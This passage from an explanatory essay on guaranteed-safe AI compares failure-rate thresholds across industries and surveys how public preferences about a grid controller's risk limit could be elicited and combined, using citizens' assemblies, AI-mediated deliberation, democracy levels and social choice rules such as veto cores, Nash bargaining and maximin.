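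Put side by side, the limits differ enormously:

| Standard | What counts as a failure | Allowed chance or frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| One day in ten years | A day with too little generating capacity | 1 in 10 |
| US core-damage benchmark | Severe damage to one reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | A dangerous failure of a safety function that runs all year | Up to about 1 in 11,400 |
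| Aviation | One catastrophic failure condition, if the aircraft flew all year | About 1 in 114,000 |
| US health goal, prompt death | The death of an average person living near the plant | 1 in 2 million |

The hospital rule's 1 in 10,000 happens to match the core-damage benchmark, but a 31-minute power cut is less serious than a damaged reactor core. A threshold therefore means little without the failure it was chosen for. Each of these failures also occurs in a machine with a known function, which a general-purpose assistant does not have.

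### Failure rates too low to test

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold of one in a billion per hour, testing could not show that an AI system met it. As with the grid model's error rate, the test would take more than 300,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 identical copies running at once. Dalrymple and colleagues give the less demanding example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. At the usual 95% confidence, a million safe miles supports only a failure rate below about one per 330,000 miles, and only while the roads stay the same.

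In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the obvious ways around the problem and concluded that none worked for life-critical software. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the growing time between failures. But to confirm that the trend continues down to a failure rate of one in a billion, engineers would again have to wait for failures that almost never happen.

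Another approach is redundancy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million hours. However, programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

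The same objection applies to Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion to combine several sensors in a car, or several models that detect malicious inputs, and multiply their failure rates. They state that this requires the failures to be independent. If just 1% of each detector's failures had a shared cause, the two detectors in the example would fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Models trained on similar data probably share more than 1% of their failures.

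Proof changes part of this because it can cover every possible input, including ones that no tester would meet in 300,000 years. In her thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann cites a US defence project in which formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. Since 2011, a supplement to aviation's main software standard has allowed manufacturers to replace some tests with proofs, though they still have to test the program on the real hardware.

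But the world model has the same testing problem. The world model for a program that must not read outside its own memory is mostly a description of the processor, and engineers can check that description on millions of identical chips. A grid model has to describe storms, ageing cables and customers, and there is only one grid to check it against. Proof can therefore make a rate of one in a billion believable for some properties of software, but Butler and Finelli's argument still applies to the grid model behind a claim about hospitals losing power.

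### What regulators asked of machine learning in 2025 and 2026

Regulators addressing machine learning have mostly focused on how companies build, test and monitor their systems. In November 2025, the European aviation regulator EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposal for trustworthy AI. EASA's approach includes "learning assurance", which means evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the resulting system works on new data. This extends the older practice of relying on rigorous software development instead of a measured failure rate.

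A United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026. It would require manufacturers to have a safety management system, present a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitor it once it is on the road. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a qualitative goal that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This fixed standard of care is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and tired ones. A verifier would still need an estimate of how often careful and competent drivers crash.

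Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan describing in advance how it will modify the device and test each change. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Such updates raise a practical difficulty for guaranteed-safe AI, because a proof about one version of a neural network does not apply to a retrained version. The verifier would have to run again after every update, and a regulator could reasonably make that a condition of the plan.

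A developer cannot copy a probability from any of these measures. They are still useful, because a proof could serve as strong evidence in the safety arguments that regulators already request. Ammann points out that a regulator would first need good reason to believe the proof applies to the system actually in use.

### What comes with a borrowed standard

The best argument for borrowing these standards is that they have had far more scrutiny than any threshold an AI company invents for itself. Before the NRC adopted its safety goals, it held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, invited public comments, and tried the goals out for two years. The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because aircraft designed with them, and with the rule against single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service.

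But much of that scrutiny concerned the industry's safety practices as a whole, including the number. Aircraft are safe partly because investigators study crashes, airlines report faults and regulators can ground a fleet. A grid controller could meet the one-in-a-billion standard on paper without any of these safeguards. The numbers also reflect old compromises, such as an accident rate from the 1960s and a price for lost power from 2013, which people today might not accept for a new technology.

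Reliability standards from other industries barely address some dangers of AI. They mostly deal with accidents, so they give little guidance on a person who deliberately looks for inputs that make a model misbehave. They also usually set limits for one aircraft or one plant at a time. If 50 regions ran the same controller, a single flaw could black out all of them at once, even though each controller met its own limit. A regulator would need an additional limit for failures that copies have in common.

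Borrowing the methods therefore makes more sense than borrowing the numbers. The grid's designers could classify failures by severity as aviation does, rule out single points of failure, and publish the prices behind each threshold as Britain did for its three-hour standard. They would still lack the agreement of the people at risk. Participants in the NRC's workshops were discussing reactors, and nobody asked patients who use ventilators at home what risk they would accept from a machine that can switch off their power.

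## Asking the people affected what they will tolerate

A patient who relies on a ventilator at home can help a power grid's designers define harm by telling them how long its battery lasts, and whether an hour's power cut with a warning is better than ten minutes without one. The patient's experience is much less help when the designers decide how probable a cut may be, because nobody can feel the difference between a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 100,000. Elicitation, which means finding out what the people affected want or will tolerate, has to cover both what counts as harm and how probable it may be, and a method that works for one may be useless for the other.

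### ARIA's call and the six teams

In October 2024, Dalrymple offered £3.4 million from ARIA's programme to two to six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. He wanted tools to help representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds, and bargaining methods for people with irreconcilable goals. He also wanted the public's societal risk curves to guide safety evaluations and deployment decisions. He had in mind results such as algorithms that the specification software could run and decision procedures that a company could write into its bylaws.

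ARIA (2024) planned for the projects to start in March 2025 and run for up to 18 months, so they should have ended by around September 2026. ARIA funded six teams, the most the call allowed. The two working most directly on elicitation are Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation and Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe's team at the Meaning Alignment Institute.

Ovadya's project, Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure, comes closest to what the grid needs. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page, the team designs deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications and coordinates putting them into practice. The team does not seem to have published a specification, a threshold or trial results. The foundation has published a guide to commissioning a deliberative process from an outside provider, and it is exploring a "case law" approach inspired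 by courts. This approach could suit a definition of harm, since people may find it easier to judge twenty particular power cuts than to draft a rule that covers them all.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue for "thick models of value" in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a position paper and the main publication from the Meaning Alignment Institute's team. These models would separate what people deeply care about from passing preferences and take account of their social setting. For example, a man who says in a survey that his own power must never go off may care more, on reflection, that his neighbour's ventilator keeps running. In *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the institute imagines AI representatives that negotiate quickly based on their constituents' values. So far this is a research programme with no thresholds that a verifier could use.

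The other four teams work on related problems. Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick studies how to combine safety preferences, and its ARIA funding supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent. Cullen O'Keefe's team at the Institute for Law & AI works on law-following AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. This approach relies on what legislatures have already decided, but most laws do not state a tolerated probability of harm. Alex Petropoulos of the think tank CFG leads a project on how AI research organisations govern themselves. A team from Birmingham and the German centre CISPA works on verifying safety without exposing private information.

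### Five ways of asking

Elicitation methods differ in what people contribute and in what a specification writer gets back.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Could it define harm? | Could it set a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answers to fixed questions | The share of people who gave each answer | Only by choosing among definitions somebody has written | Yes, but wording can change the number |
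| Citizens' assembly chosen by lot | Days of expert evidence and discussion | Recommendations and votes | Yes, in ordinary language | Yes, if the organisers ask for a number |
| Online deliberation such as Polis | Short statements, and votes on other people's statements | Groups of like-minded people, and points they share | It could list harms to include | Hardly, unless people propose and vote on numbers |
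| Values interview | An account of what matters to someone in a hard choice | A set of values, with judgments about which are wiser | It could explain why an outcome matters | No |
| AI-mediated discussion | Opinions, and criticism of drafts | A text or a budget for the group | Yes, in ordinary language | Only if the task forces people to choose a number |

Polls usually cover only a few judgments. Assemblies take a lot of participants' time, and *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that this can over-represent groups with more time and resources. Polis reaches far more people, but *AI Mediation for Deliberation* notes that voting on separate statements can miss people's reasons. On the grid, a patient and an accountant might both vote for "hospitals come first" and disagree completely about what to give up for it.

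A deliberative poll combines a survey with an assembly. Organisers ask a sample of people the same questions before and after they hear evidence and discuss it, and compare their answers with those of a control group that did not take part. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on proposals from Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. A grid regulator could use the same design to see whether people still support a threshold after discussing it. The control group would help to show whether a change came from the discussion or from news of a blackout that week.

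### What the early experiments produced

WeBuildAI, which Dalrymple's call cites, let people set the priorities of a working algorithm. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that chose which organisation received each donation of surplus food. A small group of donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as distance and poverty. The algorithm then used a model of each person's choices to cast their vote on every new donation. Lee and colleagues found that this made the allocation fairer and revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to supplying the weights for a weighted cost. It could be adapted to risk by letting people compare power grid plans with different probabilities of a blackout.

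Collective Constitutional AI drew its principles from the public. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to collect 1,127 statements from about 1,000 Americans, who cast over 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic merged overlapping statements and trained an experimental version of its model Claude on the resulting 75 principles. This version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and did equally well on language and maths. However, principles like these specify what kind of answer a model should prefer, not how often it may fail to give one.

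In a project before its ARIA work, the Meaning Alignment Institute interviewed people using a method it calls Moral Graph Elicitation. A chatbot asks people what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation, such as advising a girl who is considering an abortion. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another became wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt well represented, and the values of people with relevant experience often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them as experts. Applied to the power grid, the method might bring out a ventilator patient's view that warning of a power cut matters more than keeping the cut short, but it would not give engineers a numerical risk threshold.

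In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas machine", an AI mediator that writes statements a group can agree on. Members give their opinions privately, the AI drafts several statements, and the members criticise the group's favourite so that the AI can revise it. In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups tended to rise. For a safety specification, more agreement helps only if the statement stays precise, because everyone can endorse "the risk to hospitals should be very low" while having different risks in mind.

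### AI agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) shows how easily vague wording can produce agreement. The study tested AI agents that interview a person and then represent that person in a discussion. The researchers first had agents representing simulated people write rules for groups of AI agents in 1,000 discussions. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Disagreements appeared when the agents then had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. Setting a risk threshold is more like dividing the budget than writing the rules, because tightening the threshold means giving something up.

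Budgets also let the researchers measure influence. They scored the similarity between a person's preferred budget and the group's as 100 minus half the sum of the differences. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chooses 25% for each, the differences add up to 40 and the score is 80. Across 5,947 discussions between agents, people had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more than those on any of the other four models. If patients and an energy company negotiated a blackout limit this way, the side with the better model and instructions could shift the result.

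Anthis and colleagues then had 746 people go through three processes. In one they spoke for themselves, in another an agent spoke for them, and in the third a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

This is the strongest recent evidence that people may accept AI representatives, though the other four members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so nobody had to face a real patient who would lose power. People also changed their views more when they took part themselves. ARIA's current standard refers to what people "would endorse on reflection", and an agent that takes part in the discussion for them removes some of that reflection. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation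 at Scale* (2026), which favours such tools, concedes that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and does not show that the tools work reliably in ordinary use.

### The same risk in different words

A method that does ask for a probability faces another difficulty, because people respond differently to the same risk depending on how it is expressed. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told one group that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million. They told another group that the chance over a lifetime of 40,000 trips was about 1 in 100, which is the same risk added up. In the first group, 10% expected to use seat belts more, compared with 39% in the second.

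The wording of a risk also affects professionals' decisions. In a later experiment by Slovic and colleagues, clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent, 21% refused. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused, perhaps because they pictured the 20 violent patients.

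The same effect could occur with the hospital rule. If its limit applies to each of the region's twenty hospitals separately, organisers could truthfully describe it as one long cut per hospital every 10,000 years, or as a 1 in 17 chance of at least one long cut in the region within thirty years. People who accept the first description may reject the second.

Organisers could show every participant both descriptions and treat a threshold as settled only if the answers match. They could also let people choose between plans with known costs, but the answers can also depend on how the costs are described. Suppose the region's 200,000 customers share the £400,000 a year for backup batteries. Many people would gladly pay £2 a year to protect patients at home. Fewer might agree if they were also told that this comes to £40 billion per death avoided. Both figures describe the same choice, and leaving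 either out could change people's answers.

Asking once may not be enough. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams the company funded to collect public input found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. A verifier cannot work with a limit that changes every day, but a regulator could ask again at fixed intervals and change the limit only if a shift in opinion lasts.

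### Dread and control

People may care about more than a probability, even when they understand it. In a follow-up to the 1978 survey of League of Women Voters members in Oregon, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared the members' rankings of 30 risks with experts' rankings. The members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts ranked it 20th. Yet the members also estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an ordinary year.

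The experts' rankings largely followed expected deaths. Slovic attributed the public's rankings to two broad factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is greater for risks that could kill many people at once or that people cannot control. An AI system that can switch off a whole district is likely to score high on both factors, so the public would probably want a stricter limit for it than engineers would.

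People disagree about whether a regulator should follow such a preference. Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out, such as fairness and consent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong fear makes people neglect probability, so money goes to reducing frightening risks instead of deadlier ones. Both can be right about different people. If someone objects to AI controllers because she thinks they cause blackouts every month, she is mistaken about the facts, and better information should change her answer. But she may know the true rate and still object to a machine having that power over her, which is a value judgment. A deliberative poll could partly separate factual mistakes from values by asking people the same questions before and after they learn the figures.

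For a new AI system, however, there may be no figures. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on failure rates for high-risk AI and notes that many uses have no accident record. Participants then depend on what the organisers tell them, and a company that writes the briefing for its own controller has an interest in the result. Independent experts could write the briefing instead, and critics of the system could check it for omissions. Some information would remain secret for commercial or security reasons. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could use private information that companies and governments cannot readily share, but people would then have to trust conclusions they could not check.

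### Who counts as affected

Choosing by lot gives everyone the same chance of taking part, but it can leave out people with something at stake. If organisers draw 100 people at random from the region's 200,000 customers, the chance of including any of the 100 patients with equipment at home is only about 5%. Organisers usually adjust the draw to match the population in age, sex and education, but this would not bring in the patients. Reserving seats for the patients would ensure they are included, but somebody would have to decide how many seats to reserve.

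Existing projects have made such decisions with little public argument. In WeBuildAI, the participants themselves gave the charity's staff nearly half the voting power. Anthropic screened participants for familiarity with AI to avoid off-topic statements. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* says this raises doubts about how representative the group was. Such screening is a poor fit for safety, because the failure of a grid controller can kill people who have never heard of one.

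People in other countries are harder to include. A blackout can spread across a border, and a general-purpose model can be misused against people whose governments had no say in its release. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options for global deliberation, ranging from an independent global assembly to adding AI to the agenda of deliberations on other subjects. The Collective Intelligence Project has run worldwide consultations on AI since February 2025, and in *Democracy and AI* it describes them as the most representative source of what people want from AI. These consultations are better suited to finding out which harms people fear than to setting a risk limit for one power grid.

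Nobody can ask future people what risks they will tolerate. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. Those residents paid more attention to difficult long-term problems than residents who planned from their own perspective. Such exercises help correct short-sightedness, though the views are still those of people alive today. A fixed yearly limit on risk gives residents in 2060 the same protection as residents now, without anyone having to guess their wishes. It does not help with harms that build up over time, such as a town's growing dependence on a controller that nobody remembers how to replace.

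### Whether the answer binds the developer

Suppose an assembly with reserved seats for patients recommends a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year. The company could thank the members and keep its own limit of 1 in 10,000. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to describe how much power such a process has. Their Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5:

| Level | Power of the democratic process | What it would mean for the grid |
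|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company picks the limit |
| L1 | It informs the decision | The company reads the assembly's advice and decides |
| L2 | It produces a complete decision that applies by default | The assembly's limit applies unless the company vetoes it on grounds fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Its decision is binding if feasible | The company must use the assembly's limit |
| L4 | It also starts automatically under set conditions | A new assembly meets whenever the company replaces the controller |
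| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes | They can reopen the limit or change how members are chosen |

Most public participation efforts by AI companies are at L1. Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI there because Anthropic decided what to do with the results, though it later used one of the principles to train a model it released. They also put Meta's Community Forums on AI at L1. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which is L4, but it was not designed to represent the public. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* similarly criticizes OpenAI's grants because participation was purely advisory.

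Some companies have not reached even L1 on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about the level of risk they would accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI companies and safety organisations have in effect taken the decision about acceptable risk away from democratic processes.

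Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision burdens outsiders, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the stakes justify the expense of a democratic process. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release and decisions by AI systems that help run large-scale infrastructure. An AI system that controls a power grid meets all three conditions.

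The levels measure power, not quality, so a higher level is not always better. An L3 process that asked one badly worded question would bind the company to a poorly chosen limit. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess separately whether participants are representative and informed, whether the process resists manipulation, and whether the authority can bind itself technically and legally. Guaranteed-safe AI could help with the technical part because its proof checker could reject any controller that does not meet the assembly's limit. This would bind the company only if it could not change the limit on its own.

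Dalrymple's original "sociotechnical gate" would have been at about L4. In the thesis, Ammann still calls for accountability and ways to contest decisions, but the standard for specifications covers what they contain, not who decides it. A company could meet that standard at L1, or even L0, by correctly guessing what people want while keeping the power to change the limit later.

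## Combining conflicting preferences about risk

Suppose an energy company commits to whatever risk limit the affected people want, and they all answer honestly after hearing the evidence. A patient on a ventilator may still want a limit of 1 in a million, while a family struggling with its bills wants a looser, cheaper one. The company needs a rule for combining their answers into one limit, and choosing that rule is a value judgment.

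Suppose ten assembly members are choosing a yearly limit on the chance that the grid controller causes a long power cut for patients at home. Stricter limits mean higher bills. Three members are patients, two come from households that can barely pay their bills, and five are other customers. Each member scores every limit from 0 to 10 and accepts those with a score of 5 or more.

| Yearly limit | Each of 3 patients | Each of 5 other customers | Each of 2 poorer households | Members who accept it |
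|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

There are several ways to average everyone's preferred limit, and they give very different results even when each member has one equal vote. The plain average of the ten probabilities is about 1 in 400. The two poorer households account for four-fifths of the total, and the result would hardly change if the patients asked for zero risk. Averaging the numbers after "1 in" gives about 1 in 300,000, almost entirely because of the patients' limits. Averaging on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten counts as one step, gives about 1 in 5,000.

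### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for combining preferences. Its best-known result, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of his conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists them. The rule must handle any coherent preferences, respect unanimous ones, and not simply copy one person's ranking. How the group ranks two options must also depend only on how people rank those two.

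Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three people rank the grid plans from earlier. The first ranks them factories, smart meters, rotation; the second ranks them smart meters, rotation, factories; and the third ranks them rotation, factories, smart meters. Factories then beat smart meters, smart meters beat rotation, and rotation beats factories, each by two votes to one, so the group has no favourite.

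A designer can avoid the theorem's result by dropping one of its conditions. For a single risk limit, it is reasonable to assume that each person has a favourite and likes other limits less the further they are from it. Majority votes then produce no cycles, and the median favourite wins. In the assembly, the median is 1 in 1,000, a limit that all three patients reject.

### Which limits deserve consent

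*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) proposed using social choice theory to combine people's conflicting instructions to AI systems.

In September 2026, Chris Dong and colleagues applied it to safety in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, the ARIA-funded paper on collective consent. They ask which options society should consent to, rather than which one is best. Society may accept several options or none, and somebody chooses among the accepted ones later. This suits the open "permissible set" in the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI. One of their examples is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval.

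Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they accept. Dong and colleagues give three grounds for blocking an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A clearly better option exists. In particular, if everyone accepts some option, society should not consent to one that anybody rejects.

An approval threshold deals with the first ground by passing every option that at least a fixed share of people accept. Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions such as treating all people equally, only rules of this kind judge each option independently of the others. With a threshold of one half, the assembly's three loosest limits pass. But the threshold ignores how strongly people object, so objections from three patients who fear for their lives count the same as objections from three customers with a mild dislike.

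The Disapproval Veto Core protects minorities, using an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A group S can block option c if every member rejects it and

μ(B<sub>S</sub>(c)) > 1 − |S|/n,

where B<sub>S</sub>(c) is the set of options that every member of S prefers to c, μ is that set's share of all the options, and n is the number of people. Roughly, 30% of the people can veto the 30% of options they like least, provided they agree on which those are.

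Seven members accept 1 in 100, but the three patients reject it and rank it last. The patients can block it because they prefer four of the five options to it, and 4/5 is greater than 1 − 3/10. Two patients could not block it, because 4/5 is not greater than 1 − 2/10. The three patients cannot block 1 in 1,000 either, since they prefer only three of the five options to it. The other seven members block the two strictest limits, which leaves 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

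This rule can pass an option that most people reject, if they disagree about what would be better. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core prevents this by comparing the size of the group with s<sub>c</sub>, the number of people who accept the option. The group can block c if every member rejects it and

|S|/s<sub>c</sub> > 1 − μ(B<sub>S</sub>(c)).

An option now always fails if fewer than half accept it. The patients can also block the 1 in 1,000 option, because 3/7 is greater than 2/5, so only 1 in 10,000 remains. However, the extra veto power means that the rule sometimes leaves no option at all, whereas the Disapproval Veto Core always leaves at least one.

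Dong and colleagues address the third ground with another filter, which compares options in pairs. If the two poorer households came to accept a limit of 1 in 10,000, everyone would accept it, and the filter would remove all the other limits.

Both veto rules protect minorities in proportion to their size, so they do little for very small ones. If all 200,000 customers voted, the 100 patients at home could block the option they ranked last under the Disapproval Veto Core only if there were more than 2,000 options. In the assembly, they are protected because they hold three of the ten seats.

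Giving patients more weight has a similar effect. If each patient in the assembly counted twice, they could block 1 in 1,000 even under the Disapproval Veto Core. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should set such weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advice. But the council's members may disagree too, and would then need a rule for combining their own views.

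### Results on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on existing data and on simulated voters. In the CoVal dataset, people ranked four AI answers to ethical prompts and could flag answers as unacceptable. The political data come from surveys about real elections. In the kidney data, 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys were applied to invented recipients. In the Moral Machine data, 137 countries count as voters on policies for self-driving cars.

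| Dataset | Cases | Majority threshold passed an option that a minority could veto | Disapproval Veto Core passed an option that most people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

By definition, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core cannot make either mistake, so the simpler rules' failure rates are more informative. In the political data, typically only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core passed.

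In 235 cases, at least one option had everyone's approval. In 192 of these, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core still passed options that not everyone approved. Adding the filter reduced that number to zero.

The simulation most like choosing a risk limit places voters and options at random points on a line, and each voter accepts every option within a fixed distance. In 68 of 100 cases, the majority threshold passed an option that a minority could veto. This suggests that minority protection would matter for risk limits, though real people's views may cluster differently. None of the five datasets records people choosing a probability of harm to tolerate.

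### Bargaining when the stakes differ

The veto rules use rankings and acceptance, so they ignore how much each person stands to lose. Bargaining rules use scores. The Nash solution multiplies everyone's gains over what they would get if the talks failed, and picks the option with the highest product. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first option has the higher product, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Maximin protects the worst-off more strongly, by picking the option whose worst-off person does best.

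If everyone scores failed talks at 0, the Nash solution for the assembly is 1 in 1,000, because the product of its scores is about 39 million, compared with 34 million for 1 in 10,000. The maximin solution is 1 in 10,000, because its lowest score is 4, while the patients give 1 in 1,000 only 2.

Now suppose that a limit of 1 in 10,000 would raise bills so much that the two poorer households could not heat their homes. Those households now score that limit 1 instead of 4, and they score the stricter limits 0.

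| Rule | Original scores | If 1 in 10,000 means no heating for two households |
|---|---|---|
| Median favourite | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest average score | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nash solution | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Maximin | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Maximin protects whoever is worst off, whether a patient who fears the risk or a household that needs the benefit. The loss of heating does not affect the result of the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, because the households' ranking has hardly changed. The rule protects the cautious minority here because that minority is larger and because the limits the patients like least are the most likely to pass.

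Maximin works only if a household's score of 4 means the same as a patient's score of 4, and nobody knows how to check that. The Nash solution avoids the problem, since doubling one person's gains doubles every product and leaves the order of the options unchanged. But somebody must decide what happens if the talks fail, which is another choice of reference action. Suppose the region would then keep its human operators, and the patients score that outcome 1 while everyone else scores it 0. The Nash solution moves to 1 in 10,000. It favours people who would lose little if the talks failed, which usually excludes those who most need the controller's benefits.

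### Strategic answers

One of the poorer households could claim to give the 1 in 10,000 threshold a score of 1 even if its true score is 4. Maximin would then choose 1 in 1,000, which the household prefers, because the rule treats exaggeration the same as desperate need.

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, but people can gain by lying under their rules too. If the two households pretended to rank 1 in 10,000 last, they could block it under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, since 2/8 is greater than 1/5. No limit would remain, which would help the two households if the region then kept an arrangement they liked better.

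Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same problem in AI systems that learn from several people's comparisons. They proved that one person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. They also proved that any method under which nobody can gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of people, or a tenth for the ten-member assembly.

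Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Like Arrow's theorem, it allows people to have any preferences. Votes on a single risk limit can avoid this problem if everyone likes limits less the further they are from a favourite. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that nobody then gains by lying when the median favourite wins. If the median is 1 in 1,000, a household that wants 1 in 100 can't change the result by demanding 1 in 10.

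The median can also protect a cautious minority if the designers add fixed votes. With five extra votes for the strictest limit, the median becomes the third-strictest real answer, so the three patients would get 1 in a million. Voters still gain nothing by lying. But the designers decide how much protection to give before anyone votes, and the poorer households cannot show how much they need cheap power.

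The method is harder to extend to several harms at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the weights each person gives to different features of an outcome, so that with enough data people gain almost nothing by lying about their preferences. However, they assume that a system can adjust each feature independently, which a grid controller cannot do because reducing the risk of a blackout often raises the cost.

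### Who writes the list of options

The company could also protect its preferred limit of 1 in 100 from a veto without anyone lying. Suppose it adds limits of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, which nobody wants, to the assembly's list, and the patients rank both below 1 in 100. The patients now prefer only four of the seven options to 1 in 100, which is too few to block it under either veto rule.

This trick does not work on an approval threshold, because the threshold is applied to each option separately. For the same reason, an approval threshold cannot protect a minority the way the veto rules do.

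Dong and colleagues' definitions also work for a continuous range of options, so the organisers could let people consider every limit up to 1 in 100. The organisers would still have to choose a scale, and their choice would affect which limits a group could block. Using the Disapproval Veto Core, three patients out of ten could block limits looser than about 1 in 140 on a linear scale, or looser than about 1 in 1,600 on a logarithmic scale from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

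Developers make similar choices implicitly when they train language models. They commonly ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, this ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The same issue could arise if a safety specification's definition of harm were learned from people's comparisons.

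The Borda count also depends on which answers are listed, so adding several near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, but this requires defining when two answers are similar. A reward model doesn't always keep the Borda count's good properties either. It scores all answers with the same limited set of parameters, so it can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

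### Should preferences be the input at all?

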